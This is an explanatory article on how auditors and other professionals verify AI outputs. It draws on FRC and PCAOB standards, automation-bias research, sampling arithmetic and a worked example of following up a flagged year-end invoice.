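# "Initially trust, then verify": checking AI outputs in audit and other professional work

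## Flags, findings and what it means to verify

"Initially trust, then verify" describes a way of working with artificial intelligence (AI) in which a professional starts from a machine's output and checks it before relying on it. The output may be a transaction flagged as suspicious, a summary of a contract or the first draft of a letter. Auditors, lawyers, doctors and police officers now work like this to some degree. If they skip the check, or use one that could never reveal a mistake, they have in practice left the decision to the machine. External audit, in which an outside firm examines a company's accounts, is a good place to study this problem because auditors had written rules about evidence and doubt long before they had AI.

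### One flagged journal entry

A journal entry is a record in a company's books that moves an amount from one account to another. Most are routine, but someone who wants the company to look more profitable than it is can post a false one, so auditors search the entries for signs of fraud. *AI in audit* (2025), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), works through such a search at an invented retailer. The audit firm's tool compares each entry with all the others and flags the ones that look unusual. Some flagged entries have a value that is uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time.

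When a tool flags an entry, the auditor can see who posted it and when, its description, its value and the accounts involved. The tool also shows which of these features made the entry stand out. The auditor does not yet know whether the value is wrong or whether the entry records a real transaction, and has learned very little about the entries the tool did not flag.

In the FRC's example, the audit team follows up the flags and finds that the values are correct. It could stop there, but the values still look odd for their description, so the other journals with that description may be the odd ones. The team checks those too and finds that the transactions are genuine but the company recorded their descriptions wrongly. So there is no fraud, but there is a real flaw in the records, in entries that the tool never flagged.

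A flag is a reason to investigate, while a finding is a conclusion that a professional has reached from evidence and is accountable for. Here the team needed two rounds of work to get from flag to finding.

### What an auditor has to establish

A company's management prepares its financial statements, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022), that opinion is meant to give users of the statements more confidence in them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, and its equivalent standard, *AS 1000* (2024), puts the protection of investors first.

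Auditors must obtain "reasonable assurance", which both standards define as a high but not absolute level, so their opinion is not a guarantee. The FRC explains that the level is not absolute because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Auditors don't have to find every error, but they are concerned with material misstatements, which are errors or omissions large or important enough that they could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of the statements' users. The wrongly described journals at the invented retailer may not change any published figure.

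Audit evidence is the information on which the auditor bases the opinion. It must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. By this standard, a flag is weak evidence that an entry is false, though it is relevant to where the risk lies. The FRC expects firms to record whether a tool helps them to assess risk, to obtain evidence or both. To settle whether the entry is false, the auditor needs corroboration, meaning evidence for or against the output that comes from a source other than the tool. This could be an invoice or a bank statement, but not a second run of the same tool.

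Auditors also have a duty of professional scepticism, meaning a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence. The PCAOB requires them not to settle for less than persuasive evidence, to consider their own possible bias, and to assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest. An auditor who applied that last rule to software would start from neither belief nor disbelief, so "initially trust" is a slightly awkward fit for the profession.

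The standards define detection risk as the risk that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement that could be material. Any tool that affects where an auditor looks, including an AI tool, raises or lowers this risk, even if nobody cites its output as evidence.

### Four kinds of output, and how each can be wrong

People speak of "checking the AI" as if it were one task. It depends a good deal on what the tool has produced.

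| Output | Example in an audit | Wrong in what it contains | Wrong in what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A journal marked as unusual | The entry is in order | A bad entry carries no flag |
| Extraction | Payment terms copied out of a contract | The terms differ from the contract | A relevant clause is missing |
| Summary | A digest of a year's board minutes | A statement is invented or distorted | A matter that bears on risk is missing |
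| Draft | The first version of a working paper | The conclusion does not follow from the evidence | Contrary evidence is missing |

For written output, the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists five defects of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots: fabricated information, omissions, distortions of meaning or emphasis, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. These defects affect some entries in the table more than others. An extraction is right if the tool has pulled out everything the auditor asked for and nothing else. It is easy to check for content that doesn't belong by comparing each extract with the contract. Omissions are harder to find, because somebody has to know what else the contract contains.

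A summary has no fixed right answer. It has to leave things out, so whether an omission is an error depends on what the reader needs. The FRC gives the example of an auditor who asks a tool to summarise a complex document without further instructions. The tool may shorten every part by about the same amount, although some parts matter far more to the audit. A draft can also fail because its argument is bad, even if every sentence is true.

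Sometimes the output is correct but the reader misunderstands it. In another of the FRC's examples, a tool searches a set of contracts for leases and summarises the sections where it finds them. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and so doesn't look for other obligations that the accounts may need to reflect. Comparing the summary with the lease clauses would not reveal this mistake.

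A false positive is an item the tool flags although nothing is wrong with it, and a false negative is an item that is wrong but that the tool does not flag. Both counts depend on what "wrong" means, so a flagging tool's error rate means little until someone has said which errors it covers. At the FRC's retailer, the flagged journals were false positives. The journals with bad descriptions were false negatives if the purpose was to find faulty records, but passing over them was correct if the purpose was to find fraud.

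### The two human failures

Each way an output can be wrong has a matching human error. A person can accept something wrong, which psychologists call a commission error, or overlook something the tool did not mention, which is an omission error. Psychologists were studying both in aviation well before today's tools existed.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer. Across eight trials, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. One group had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do, while the other had only the instruments. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students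 followed 3.92 of them on average.

The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always accurate. Afterwards, the students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable. They had followed its mistakes even though they underestimated its reliability. They were undergraduates earning course credit, not pilots, so the numbers won't carry over to professionals, but the result is evidence against the idea that warning people about a tool is enough.

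The tendency to accept a machine's output with too little challenge is called automation bias. Definitions vary in scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, which fits commission errors best. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on biased hiring decisions, quotes an older definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That definition expressly includes both kinds of error and suits audit better, because an auditor who never looks at an unflagged entry has no contradicting information to discount.

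In *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI in clinical decisions, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of taking a missing alert as positive reassurance. They imagine a radiology department whose software detects 95% of lung nodules. Its radiologists must record their own opinion before they see the software's flags, which protects them against bad flags. But when the software flags nothing, the radiologist has no finding to challenge and looks less carefully, so a nodule from the missed 5% goes undetected. The record then shows a mistake by the doctor and doesn't mention the software.

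This is a thought experiment, and nobody has tested the concept. It is also less new than its name suggests, because Karraz and Shahin treat automation bias as a response to a recommendation that is present, but Mosier's definition already covers cases where a tool fails to detect a problem. Their practical point is stronger, that a safeguard triggered by a flag does nothing for unflagged items.

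### Two readings of the phrase

"Initially trust, then verify" can mean two quite different things.

On one reading of "initially trust, then verify", the auditor treats the output as a lead, using it only to decide where to look until someone has corroborated it. "Trust" here means only thinking the lead is worth some time. On the other reading, the auditor accepts the output now and checks it later. The summary goes into the file, colleagues start to build on it, and someone will go back to the source when there is time.

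Treating an AI output as a lead looks much like accepting it and verifying it later, as long as everyone does the checking. If the check never happens, a lead supports no conclusion and leaves a visible gap, whereas an accepted output stays in the file and after a few weeks looks like everything else in it.

Many people say they would skip checks. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 users of an AI system for literature reviews how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. After only a short time with the system, 22 rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 19 rated it at 1 or 2. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of the language-model users surveyed said they always verify outputs, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Both studies recorded what people said about their attitudes and habits, and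 neither observed what they actually did. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. Someone who has already accepted an output is in the same position, because correcting it takes work and leaving it alone takes none.

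Accepting an AI output first and checking it later is fast, and it may be sensible for low-stakes work that is easy to undo. For anything that supports an audit opinion, treating the output as a lead is the approach that fits the standards, because an auditor can't base a conclusion on evidence that hasn't been obtained yet.

This approach has a limit, though, when applied to items without flags. If auditors can't rely on an output until someone corroborates it, the absence of a flag doesn't clear an entry, and a strict auditor would have to examine the whole ledger, which would defeat the purpose of buying the tool. Auditors therefore have to place some trust in the tool, and it is better to establish that trust before the tool is in use, through certification, in which the audit firm tests the tool and approves it for a stated purpose.

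The better-known "trust, but verify" has the same ambiguity. It is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous in English during arms-control talks with the Soviet Union. He used it about the 1987 treaty, which included extensive verification procedures. The talk of trust was a courtesy, and the two sides relied on the procedures to check compliance. An office that borrows the slogan without any procedures is expressing trust but has no means of verifying.

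Rochia (2026), a former compliance officer in France's public finance administration, would drop the initial trust altogether. In his opinion piece *Don't Trust. Verify*, he argues that most human approval of AI output is only review, in which the reader asks whether the answer looks acceptable. For him, verification means examining how the answer came about, including the inputs, the assumptions, the alternatives and whatever the system could not have produced. In his example, someone reviews and approves an AI summary of a regulation, then uses it for a decision. Somebody challenges the decision weeks later, and the organisation can't reconstruct the reasoning behind the summary.

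Rochia is right that a fluent answer passes a plausibility test too easily. But his standard is very demanding, and he concedes that most AI outputs don't expose the elements it requires. Auditors often don't need them. If the invoice, the delivery record and the bank statement all match a figure the model extracted, it hardly matters how the model arrived at it. Similarly, the FRC says that where a team has checked all of a research tool's outputs against the cited sources, it may be appropriate to document less about the tool itself. Rochia's argument has more force where no document can settle the matter, such as when a rule is ambiguous. In those cases the reviewer has to redo the reasoning, whatever the model did.

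### When a check is worth having

All of these slogans leave out whether the check works. The practical test is whether it catches errors that would otherwise pass, and how much time and money it takes.

A check adds little if a later procedure would have caught the same error. The usual measure is the catch rate, the share of errors in AI outputs that human review finds. Calculating it requires knowing how many errors the review missed as well as how many it found. Checking also takes reviewers' time, delays the work, and can lead reviewers to change correct outputs. An auditor who reads a full year of board minutes to check a two-page summary will catch more errors than one who skims the summary, but will use up much of the time the summary was meant to save.

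The comparison also has to cover the whole task, because counting only the misses could lead someone to reject an aid that helps overall. Skitka's students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than those without it, but they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, averaging 88.67 against 83.68.

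## Deciding how much checking an output needs

A firm that uses an AI tool can check every output, check a sample, or test the tool beforehand and rely on the results. Most firms combine these, so the debate is about how much of each to use.

Factories faced the same choice over parts from suppliers. According to course notes from the University of Rhode Island, a buyer can skip inspection if the supplier's process is stable and has met its quality requirements, and should inspect every part if the part is critical enough. Sampling suits most other cases, for instance where the test destroys the part. The statistician W. E. Deming thought sampling a waste of money and, as Baudin (2017) recounts, objected that it guarantees some customers a defective product. He proposed that the buyer instead divide the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of letting a bad one through. If the share of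 bad parts is higher than that ratio, the buyer should inspect every part, and otherwise none.

Papadakis applied Deming's criterion to manufacturing cases. He points out that the criterion assumes someone is monitoring the process continuously, so that no batch arrives from a period when the process was out of control. In several of his cases, the process never became good enough, and the factory had to keep inspecting every part.

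### The FRC's method

The fullest official method for audit is the FRC's March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI. An agentic tool pursues a goal over several steps with some autonomy. In its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator and says it is not a response to quality problems the FRC had found.

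The FRC starts from three risks. The first is that the output is deficient, for example because the model invents something or because someone gave it last year's memo as background. The second is that people misuse a sound output, as when an auditor mistakes a summary of lease clauses for a summary of whole contracts. The third is that the firm's methodology falls short of auditing standards, even when the tool works and everyone follows instructions. For example, a tool may report on every item in a population but provide less information about each item than ordinary testing would. If the methodology allows auditors to treat those reports as equal to evidence from ordinary testing, checking individual outputs won't fix the problem.

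Against deficient outputs, the FRC lists four mitigations:

- **Design:** the firm can split a task into smaller steps, make the tool cite its sources, or have one model criticise another's work.
- **Certification:** the firm's tests cover typical cases, odd cases and known weaknesses such as overconfidence. It usually can't examine the training data of a model it buys in, so the tests carry more weight than they would for ordinary software.
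- **Staff education and governance:** this covers training, and rules about when people may use the tool and who writes the prompts.
- **Human review and oversight:** people review final outputs, and they also step in at set points while an agentic tool is still working.

A firm may review a tool's outputs less if the tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a poorer guide to how the tool will perform, so the firm may have to review more. The FRC will accept a less accurate tool if the procedure as a whole reduces the risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternatives would.

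None of this guidance sets numerical thresholds, and the FRC leaves the amount of checking to professional judgement, so it is important to document that judgement. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says that in an investigation the FRC will expect records of why the audit firm chose the tool, how the firm tested it, how far the team used it, what review the team did and why the team thought the results were reliable enough.

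### Board minutes: the auditor still reads them

Auditors read a client's board minutes to understand the business and spot risks. In the first of the FRC's two worked examples, an imaginary firm builds a tool that summarises the minutes and points to the parts most likely to matter.

The firm has designed the tool carefully. The tool splits the minutes into indexed segments so that each statement in the summary can cite one. It summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes that only emerge across meetings, and combines the results. Specialists write the prompts, which tell the model to include a matter when in doubt. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and warns staff about the faults it finds.

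The firm's methodology still requires the auditor to read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. If the summary conflicts with what the auditor already knew about the company, or affects the risk assessment, the auditor must also study the cited passages in more detail.

The tool helps the auditor concentrate on the right passages and may bring up something a tired reader would miss, but the auditor still has to read the minutes. In theory, the firm could have built a more complex system that would let the auditor skip them. It doubted that current models could do this reliably, and judged that having someone read the minutes was more efficient. Because someone reads them, the firm can also certify a tool that makes more mistakes than it could otherwise accept.

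### Contracts: nobody checks each classification

The second example is about revenue. Auditors test some of a company's customer contracts to see whether it has accounted for the revenue correctly. They often choose the riskier contracts, but in this example the tool selects which ones to test.

A language model reads every contract and extracts content that may signal risk. Some signals are unambiguous, such as a refund clause or a term longer than a set limit. Others need judgement, such as whether the things the company has promised to deliver are distinct from one another, and the model assesses each of these under a separate prompt. An ordinary calculation turns the signals into a score, and the auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold.

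The auditor considers whether the overall result fits what the team knows about the company and answers any questions the tool escalates as uncertain, but nobody reviews the classifications one by one. Most of the assurance comes from certification. The firm tests each prompt, the weights behind the score and the tool as a whole, and includes deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the model passes them to a human. The FRC reasons that, with so little human review to change the results, performance in testing should be a good proxy for performance in use. The firm can also lower the score threshold, which catches more of the risky contracts but gives the auditors more to test.

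The auditors then test the selected contracts in detail. As they do, they should watch for signs that the tool has sorted the contracts badly or that the unselected ones are riskier than expected. One misuse of the tool that the FRC lists is believing that the low-scoring contracts are no longer anyone's responsibility.

### Why the answers differ

The FRC's main reason is how the firm will use the output. Auditors use a contract score only to choose which contracts to examine, and they draw their conclusions from the contracts themselves. If the tool selects a harmless contract, they do one unnecessary test. Missing a risky contract is a real loss, but every way of choosing a sample leaves contracts out, and the firm can compare the tool with its earlier methods. A summary of minutes, however, shapes what the auditor believes about the company, and the auditor can't tell from the summary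 alone that an item is missing.

The amount of checking work supports the same conclusion. One person can read a year's minutes, but reviewing every classification would mean reading every contract, which is the work the firm built the tool to avoid.

The kind of task matters too. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four AI models on document work that financial firms do daily. The models extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error, though the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. When they summarised real filings, their stated confidence was almost no help in predicting which statements were wrong, scoring 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. A reviewer therefore can't check only the statements the model was least confident about. The models were right only about 89% of the time when they had to apply a regulatory category to a client. Deciding whether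 two promises in a contract are distinct, as in the contract example, looks more like that task than like copying out a fee, so AI may be less reliable there.

The weakest safeguard in the contract example is the instruction to stay alert. An auditor who tests only high-scoring contracts learns little about the others, and the example has no step for testing a few low-scoring ones at random. Adding one would take little work, and *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) gives some reason to think it would help. The study simulated case reviews in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. In one version staff reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, and in the other they could also give unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the share of detectable errors that the AI caught fell from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions reaching the study's target fell from 21 to 17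 with flags alone, but only from 27 to 25 with the combination. The combination was more vulnerable to staff failing to correct errors in flagged cases, because those cases got no ordinary review afterwards.

### A rule for a single item

A simple sum can discipline the judgement that the FRC asks for. Check an item when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss if the error passes, and c is the cost of the check. This is Deming's tipping point with an allowance for checks that miss things.

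Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a tool's extractions contain an error, a check catches 70% of errors, and each undetected error costs the firm £5,000. Checking one extraction costs £40 in staff time. Each check then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × £5,000, or £70, which is more than it costs, so the firm should check every extraction. If only 0.5% of extractions contain an error, each check prevents an expected loss of £17.50, and the firm should check a sample instead. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 1.1%.

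Sampling is useful because it tells the firm whether p has changed. By the formula, each check still loses money, since it costs £40 and prevents £17.50 of losses. But if the error rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, full checking would become worthwhile again, and a firm that had stopped checking wouldn't know. Continuous monitoring, which Deming assumes, provides the same information.

When L is small, doing no checking can be sensible. The FRC publishes a web version of its guidance that an AI tool converted from the PDF. A notice at the top warns that no human has verified the conversion and refers readers to the PDF for the official text. Mistakes in the conversion should do little harm as long as people read the notice.

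### What a clean test proves

Firms would like to learn p, the true error rate, from testing. Say a firm tests 60 outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, this result would be unlikely but quite possible, with a probability of 0.95^60, or 4.6%.

Statisticians usually work at 95% confidence, which here means ruling out an error rate only if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. After k clean outputs, the highest error rate not ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. For 60 outputs, it is 4.9%.

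Auditors have long used this arithmetic to test companies' controls. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces the limits, some of which are shown below, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' guide to audit sampling.

| Outputs tested | Highest plausible error rate if the firm finds no errors | If it finds one error |
|---|---|---|
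| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

In the £40 example, the firm can drop routine checking only if the error rate is below about 1.1%. After 60 outputs with no errors, the rate could still be 4.9%, and each check would then be worth about £170. The firm would need about 260 outputs with no errors to show that the rate is low enough, and if it found a single error among 300, it would have to go back to checking everything.

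These limits assume that the test outputs resemble the ones in live use and that the testers notice every error. If they notice only 70% of errors, finding none in 60 outputs is compatible with an error rate of about 7%.

Sampling is also unlikely to catch rare problems. If one contract in 1,000 has a hidden side deal, a random sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it. Sampling is good at finding recurring faults, such as a type of clause that the tool always misreads.

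### Where the rule's numbers go wrong

A single p can hide large differences between tasks. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading AI models synthetic audit files and asked them to complete the workpapers, the documents that record an auditor's procedures and conclusions. A workpaper passed only if it met every criterion, and there were about ten criteria on average. The best model passed on 69.17% of single attempts, so p for a whole workpaper was about 31%, compared with 2% for one extraction in the example.

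The same model passed 44.44% of the tasks on all eight attempts. If it had a 69% chance of passing each attempt at every task, it would have passed all eight on only about 5% of tasks, so the failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. A firm that uses one average p will check easy work too much and hard work too little.

The 70% catch rate is probably too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them. If d is 0.3, the value of the check falls from £70 to £30, which is less than it costs. The firm should then look for a better check rather than stop checking, because each unchecked item still carries an expected loss of £100.

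People also tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average, and they missed a smaller share when such cells were more common. Taking a majority vote among several students increased the misses at 10%, because when each student is more likely than not to miss a cell, a majority of them is even more likely to miss it. Researchers have found the same pattern of missing rare items in radiology and airport baggage screening. If an AI tool errs 2% of the time, the errors an auditor is looking for are rarer than the cancerous cells were in these experiments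 at 10%.

Reviewers' beliefs about the tool's accuracy also matter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings, and told it that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This is not direct evidence about people, but Lijo's mathematical model of checking suggests that trusting a tool too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. In an example where finding an error takes five minutes on average, trusting the tool ten times too much can add about 33 minutes per task, including the time spent dealing with the extra errors, while trusting it ten times too little adds about 7. A firm that is unsure of the error rate p should therefore guess high.

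L is the hardest number to estimate. Investors bear much of the loss from a bad audit, so a firm that counts only its own exposure will check too little. The formula also treats each item separately, but the same small mistake in 500 extractions can add up to a material misstatement. Auditors still need enough evidence to support their opinion, even when it is expensive to get. Under International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200, difficulty, time or cost is not in itself a valid reason to omit a procedure that has no alternative. The formula is useful for deciding how much checking to do beyond that minimum.

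### Every output, or many imperfect checks

In 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) said in an ethics opinion that a lawyer may need to do less checking when using a tool designed for legal work, particularly if past experience gives the lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on it. The ABA also suggested that a lawyer with many contracts to summarise might test the tool on a small subset and, if the summaries are accurate, not review the whole set by hand. Mississippi's bar repeated the point about experience and advised lawyers to "trust but verify".

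The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) rejects most of this. It argues that vendors constantly change models, settings and document readers, so good results last week are weak evidence about today. The ABA itself calls the technology "a rapidly moving target" and cites a Stanford study in which legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The article concludes that a lawyer must independently confirm every citation, quotation and holding, whatever the tool's record. It allows subset tests as support for triage or a first pass, if they are recent, specific to the matter and run on the actual tool and documents.

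The National Law Review's position is closer to the FRC's than its tone suggests. The FRC also treats certification as valid for one tool in one use, and suggests that firms recertify when an update materially changes how the tool performs. The two differ mainly over what a good test result can justify. In the FRC's contract example, it replaces item-by-item review altogether, which the National Law Review would be unlikely to accept for anything that affects a client's rights.

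The opposing argument is that people never carefully reviewed everything anyway. In Nyenrode Business University's *AI in auditing* (2026), Arno Schalck, technology chief of the accounting group PIA, says AI now performs hundreds of quality checks on a single file, sometimes more than a thousand. He says that in the past, people never did many of those checks or merely ticked them off. He considers the change an improvement even if only 90% of the checks are correct.

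An invented example shows why he might be right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contracts contain a problem. A team that reads 50 at random and catches 95% of the problems in them will find about one. A tool that scans all 1,000 and flags 60% of the bad ones will flag 12. If auditors confirm 70% of those, they will find about eight.

But Schalck's comparison is with checks that nobody did. If the AI replaces a check that someone used to do well, 90% may be a step down. A thousand checks at 90% also means about 100 wrong results in one file. Some will be false alarms that waste time, and others will be false reassurance. Niels van Nieuw Amerongen, the professor who appears with him in the article, agrees that AI can check more than people can, but warns that users become complacent and that good results on past data don't guarantee good results with a new client. (PIA sponsors his chair, so he had no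 obvious motive to be hard on the idea.)

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest form of control, but says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Reviewing only aggregate results is manageable at high volume, but reviewers discover harm to individuals late. The paper proposes combining the two, with aggregate review in general and individual approval for decisions above a certain value or involving vulnerable people.

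Another compromise is to use the tool's stated confidence to decide what to review. In Ahuja's tests, when the tool stated no confidence, reviewers had to check all of its output because they had no basis for skipping any of it. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share they had to review fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool also check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but this took almost twice as long, and errors exceeded the limit slightly more often.

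For audit, it seems sensible to divide the checking as the FRC's two examples do. People should review every output when there are few and each is important, or when nobody can specify a right answer well enough to test for it. Testing the tool makes more sense when it produces many similar outputs that feed into further work, provided someone also examines a random sample of what it passed over.

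### What the guidance does about automation bias

*How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), collects reactions from the profession. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, welcomes the framework but complains that the material on automation bias is "buried in just a single paragraph, on Page 35", while process and compliance get much more detail. He also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, since most AI in audit comes as a feature of products firms already use. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, adds that smaller firms lack the specialist teams needed for much of what the FRC describes.

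Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who sat on the working group behind the guidance, says the group wanted to make clear that no firm can guarantee the exact output it needs every time. The FRC wrote the guidance for firms' central technical teams, but he advises front-line auditors to concentrate on its two examples.

Clark's count is a little unfair, because the FRC mentions automation bias in five places, including its advice on reviewing outputs, on overseeing agentic tools and on training auditors to use the board-minutes summary. It also suggests that reviewers may form an independent view and compare the output with it, for example by listing a company's risks themselves before judging the tool's list. This is a countermeasure to automation bias, though the FRC doesn't present it as one. Mostly the FRC asks reviewers to be aware of the bias, and it recommends training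 in "strategies for avoiding it" without naming any. Awareness may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed it.

The omission matters because firms can trade the four mitigations off against each other. The FRC lets a firm review less when a tool tests well, which makes sense if reviewers spot errors equally well whatever the tool's record. The prevalence results suggest that people get worse at spotting errors when they rarely see them. A firm that improves its tool and then cuts back on review may therefore be cutting a check that has already weakened, and it won't know unless it measures how well its reviewers catch errors.

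## Following a flag through to a conclusion

To check a flagged entry, an auditor needs evidence from another source. Looking at the entry again won't achieve much, because it shows the same figures that made the tool flag it. Before gathering the evidence, the auditor should know what it would look like if the entry were wrong.

### Seven steps for one invoice

Following up a flag takes about seven steps. Auditing standards require some of them, and the others are good practice. Suppose a company's financial year ended on 31 December, and a tool compares its sales invoices with its shipping records. The tool flags a £180,000 invoice dated 30 December because the recorded shipping date is 4 January.

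1. **Record the flag and the reason for it.** The auditor notes which invoice the tool flagged, what made it stand out, and which version and settings of the tool the team was using. Otherwise nobody can reproduce the flag later.
2. **Write down the suspected error and the innocent explanations.** The suspected error is that the company counted January revenue in December. But the contract may have passed ownership to the customer before shipping, or a clerk may have mistyped the shipping date. An auditor who writes these down before talking to anyone is less likely to settle for the first story that fits. This matters even more when a flag points to a person, because organisations that ignored innocent explanations have made wrongful accusations.
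3. **Choose evidence that doesn't depend on the tool.** It also has to be able to tell the explanations apart. The carrier's records show when the goods left, and the signed contract shows when ownership passed. The customer's payment in February suggests that the sale was real, but the customer would have paid then in either case, so it doesn't help to decide which year the revenue belongs to.
4. **Obtain the evidence.** If possible, the auditor asks the carrier directly instead of taking a copy from the sales department. If the carrier doesn't reply, the flag stays open. Running out of time doesn't turn it into a false positive.
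5. **Reach a conclusion.** If the goods left in January and ownership passed on dispatch, December revenue contains a misstatement of £180,000. If ownership passed in December, the flag is a false positive. If the goods really left on 30 December and a clerk mistyped the date, the revenue is right, but the company may have a control deficiency, meaning a weakness in the procedures it uses to prevent or detect errors. One invoice can reveal both a misstatement and a control deficiency.
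6. **Record why.** A reviewer learns nothing from the word "cleared". The auditor should identify the document that settled the question and what it showed.
7. **Ask what the result means for unflagged items.** Suppose the company invoiced early because one warehouse bills large orders before dispatch. Other December invoices from that warehouse may be wrong too, including any where somebody entered a shipping date to match the invoice and so left the tool nothing to flag. The auditor should pick these out by warehouse and date.

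In the FRC's example of an invented retailer, the team found its only real problem in journals that the tool had not flagged. Once every flag has an answer, it is easy to stop without asking about the unflagged items.

### Why explanations are weak evidence

The quickest way to clear the invoice is to ask the sales manager, who might say that the customer wanted the goods held until January. That may be true, but a manager who had moved the revenue forward to hit a target would have good reason to give the same answer. An explanation that the auditor would hear whether or not the entry is wrong shouldn't change the auditor's mind much. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) points out that, under the board's existing standards, inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence for a conclusion.

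The manager's answer is still a useful lead. If the customer did ask the company to hold the goods, there should be a written request, and the auditor can ask the customer to confirm it.

Auditors may find it hard to stay this detached from management's account. Li's *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey* reviews research on how auditors use data analysis. Li suggests that material such as emails, which can be read in several ways, may push auditors back towards management's explanation. Li also describes an experiment in which auditors gave less weight to evidence against management when it came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

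Asking the tool to explain a flag has a different weakness, which is that the explanation only restates the data that produced the flag. The tool may correctly report that it flagged the invoice because the two dates don't match, and this helps the auditor decide what to look for. But if the shipping date was mistyped, the explanation will repeat the error. A language model could add a convincing paragraph about how companies record revenue early, and the auditor would know no more about when these goods left the warehouse.

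For the flagged invoice, the possible sources compare as follows.

| Source | Where it comes from | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's reason for the flag | The company's own data | Why the invoice stood out |
| The sales manager's explanation | The company | Which documents ought to exist |
| A shipping report from the company | The company's systems | Whether its internal records agree |
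| A delivery record from the carrier | An outside party | When the goods left |
| A payment record from the bank | An outside party | That the customer paid, but not when the goods left |

The bank record is probably the hardest of these for the company to fake, but it doesn't answer the question. Auditors need evidence that is both reliable and relevant, and they can be tempted to accept a very reliable document about something slightly different.

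### What the PCAOB requires

The PCAOB amended two of its standards, AS 1105 on audit evidence and AS 2301 on how auditors respond to risk, because more auditors were using software to analyse entire populations of transactions. Such an analysis can return dozens or hundreds of items that need a closer look. In its oversight, the PCAOB had found auditors who broke its standards when evaluating some of these items.

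Most of the new material on flags concerns the "test of details", in which an auditor examines particular items in an account, such as the date or amount of a transaction or the terms of a contract. In an analytical procedure, the auditor usually compares a recorded figure with the one they would expect. Auditors must use tests of details for significant risks, including the risk of fraud, rather than rely on analytical procedures alone.

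Under the new paragraph .49 of AS 2301, an auditor who identifies items for further investigation in a test of details should determine whether the items, individually and in the aggregate, indicate misstatements or deficiencies in the company's controls over financial reporting. Ten invoices of £20,000 that fall a few days on the wrong side of the year end may look trivial one at a time, but together they misstate revenue by £200,000. Even if all the amounts are right, many mismatched dates could show that nobody at the company compares invoices with shipments.

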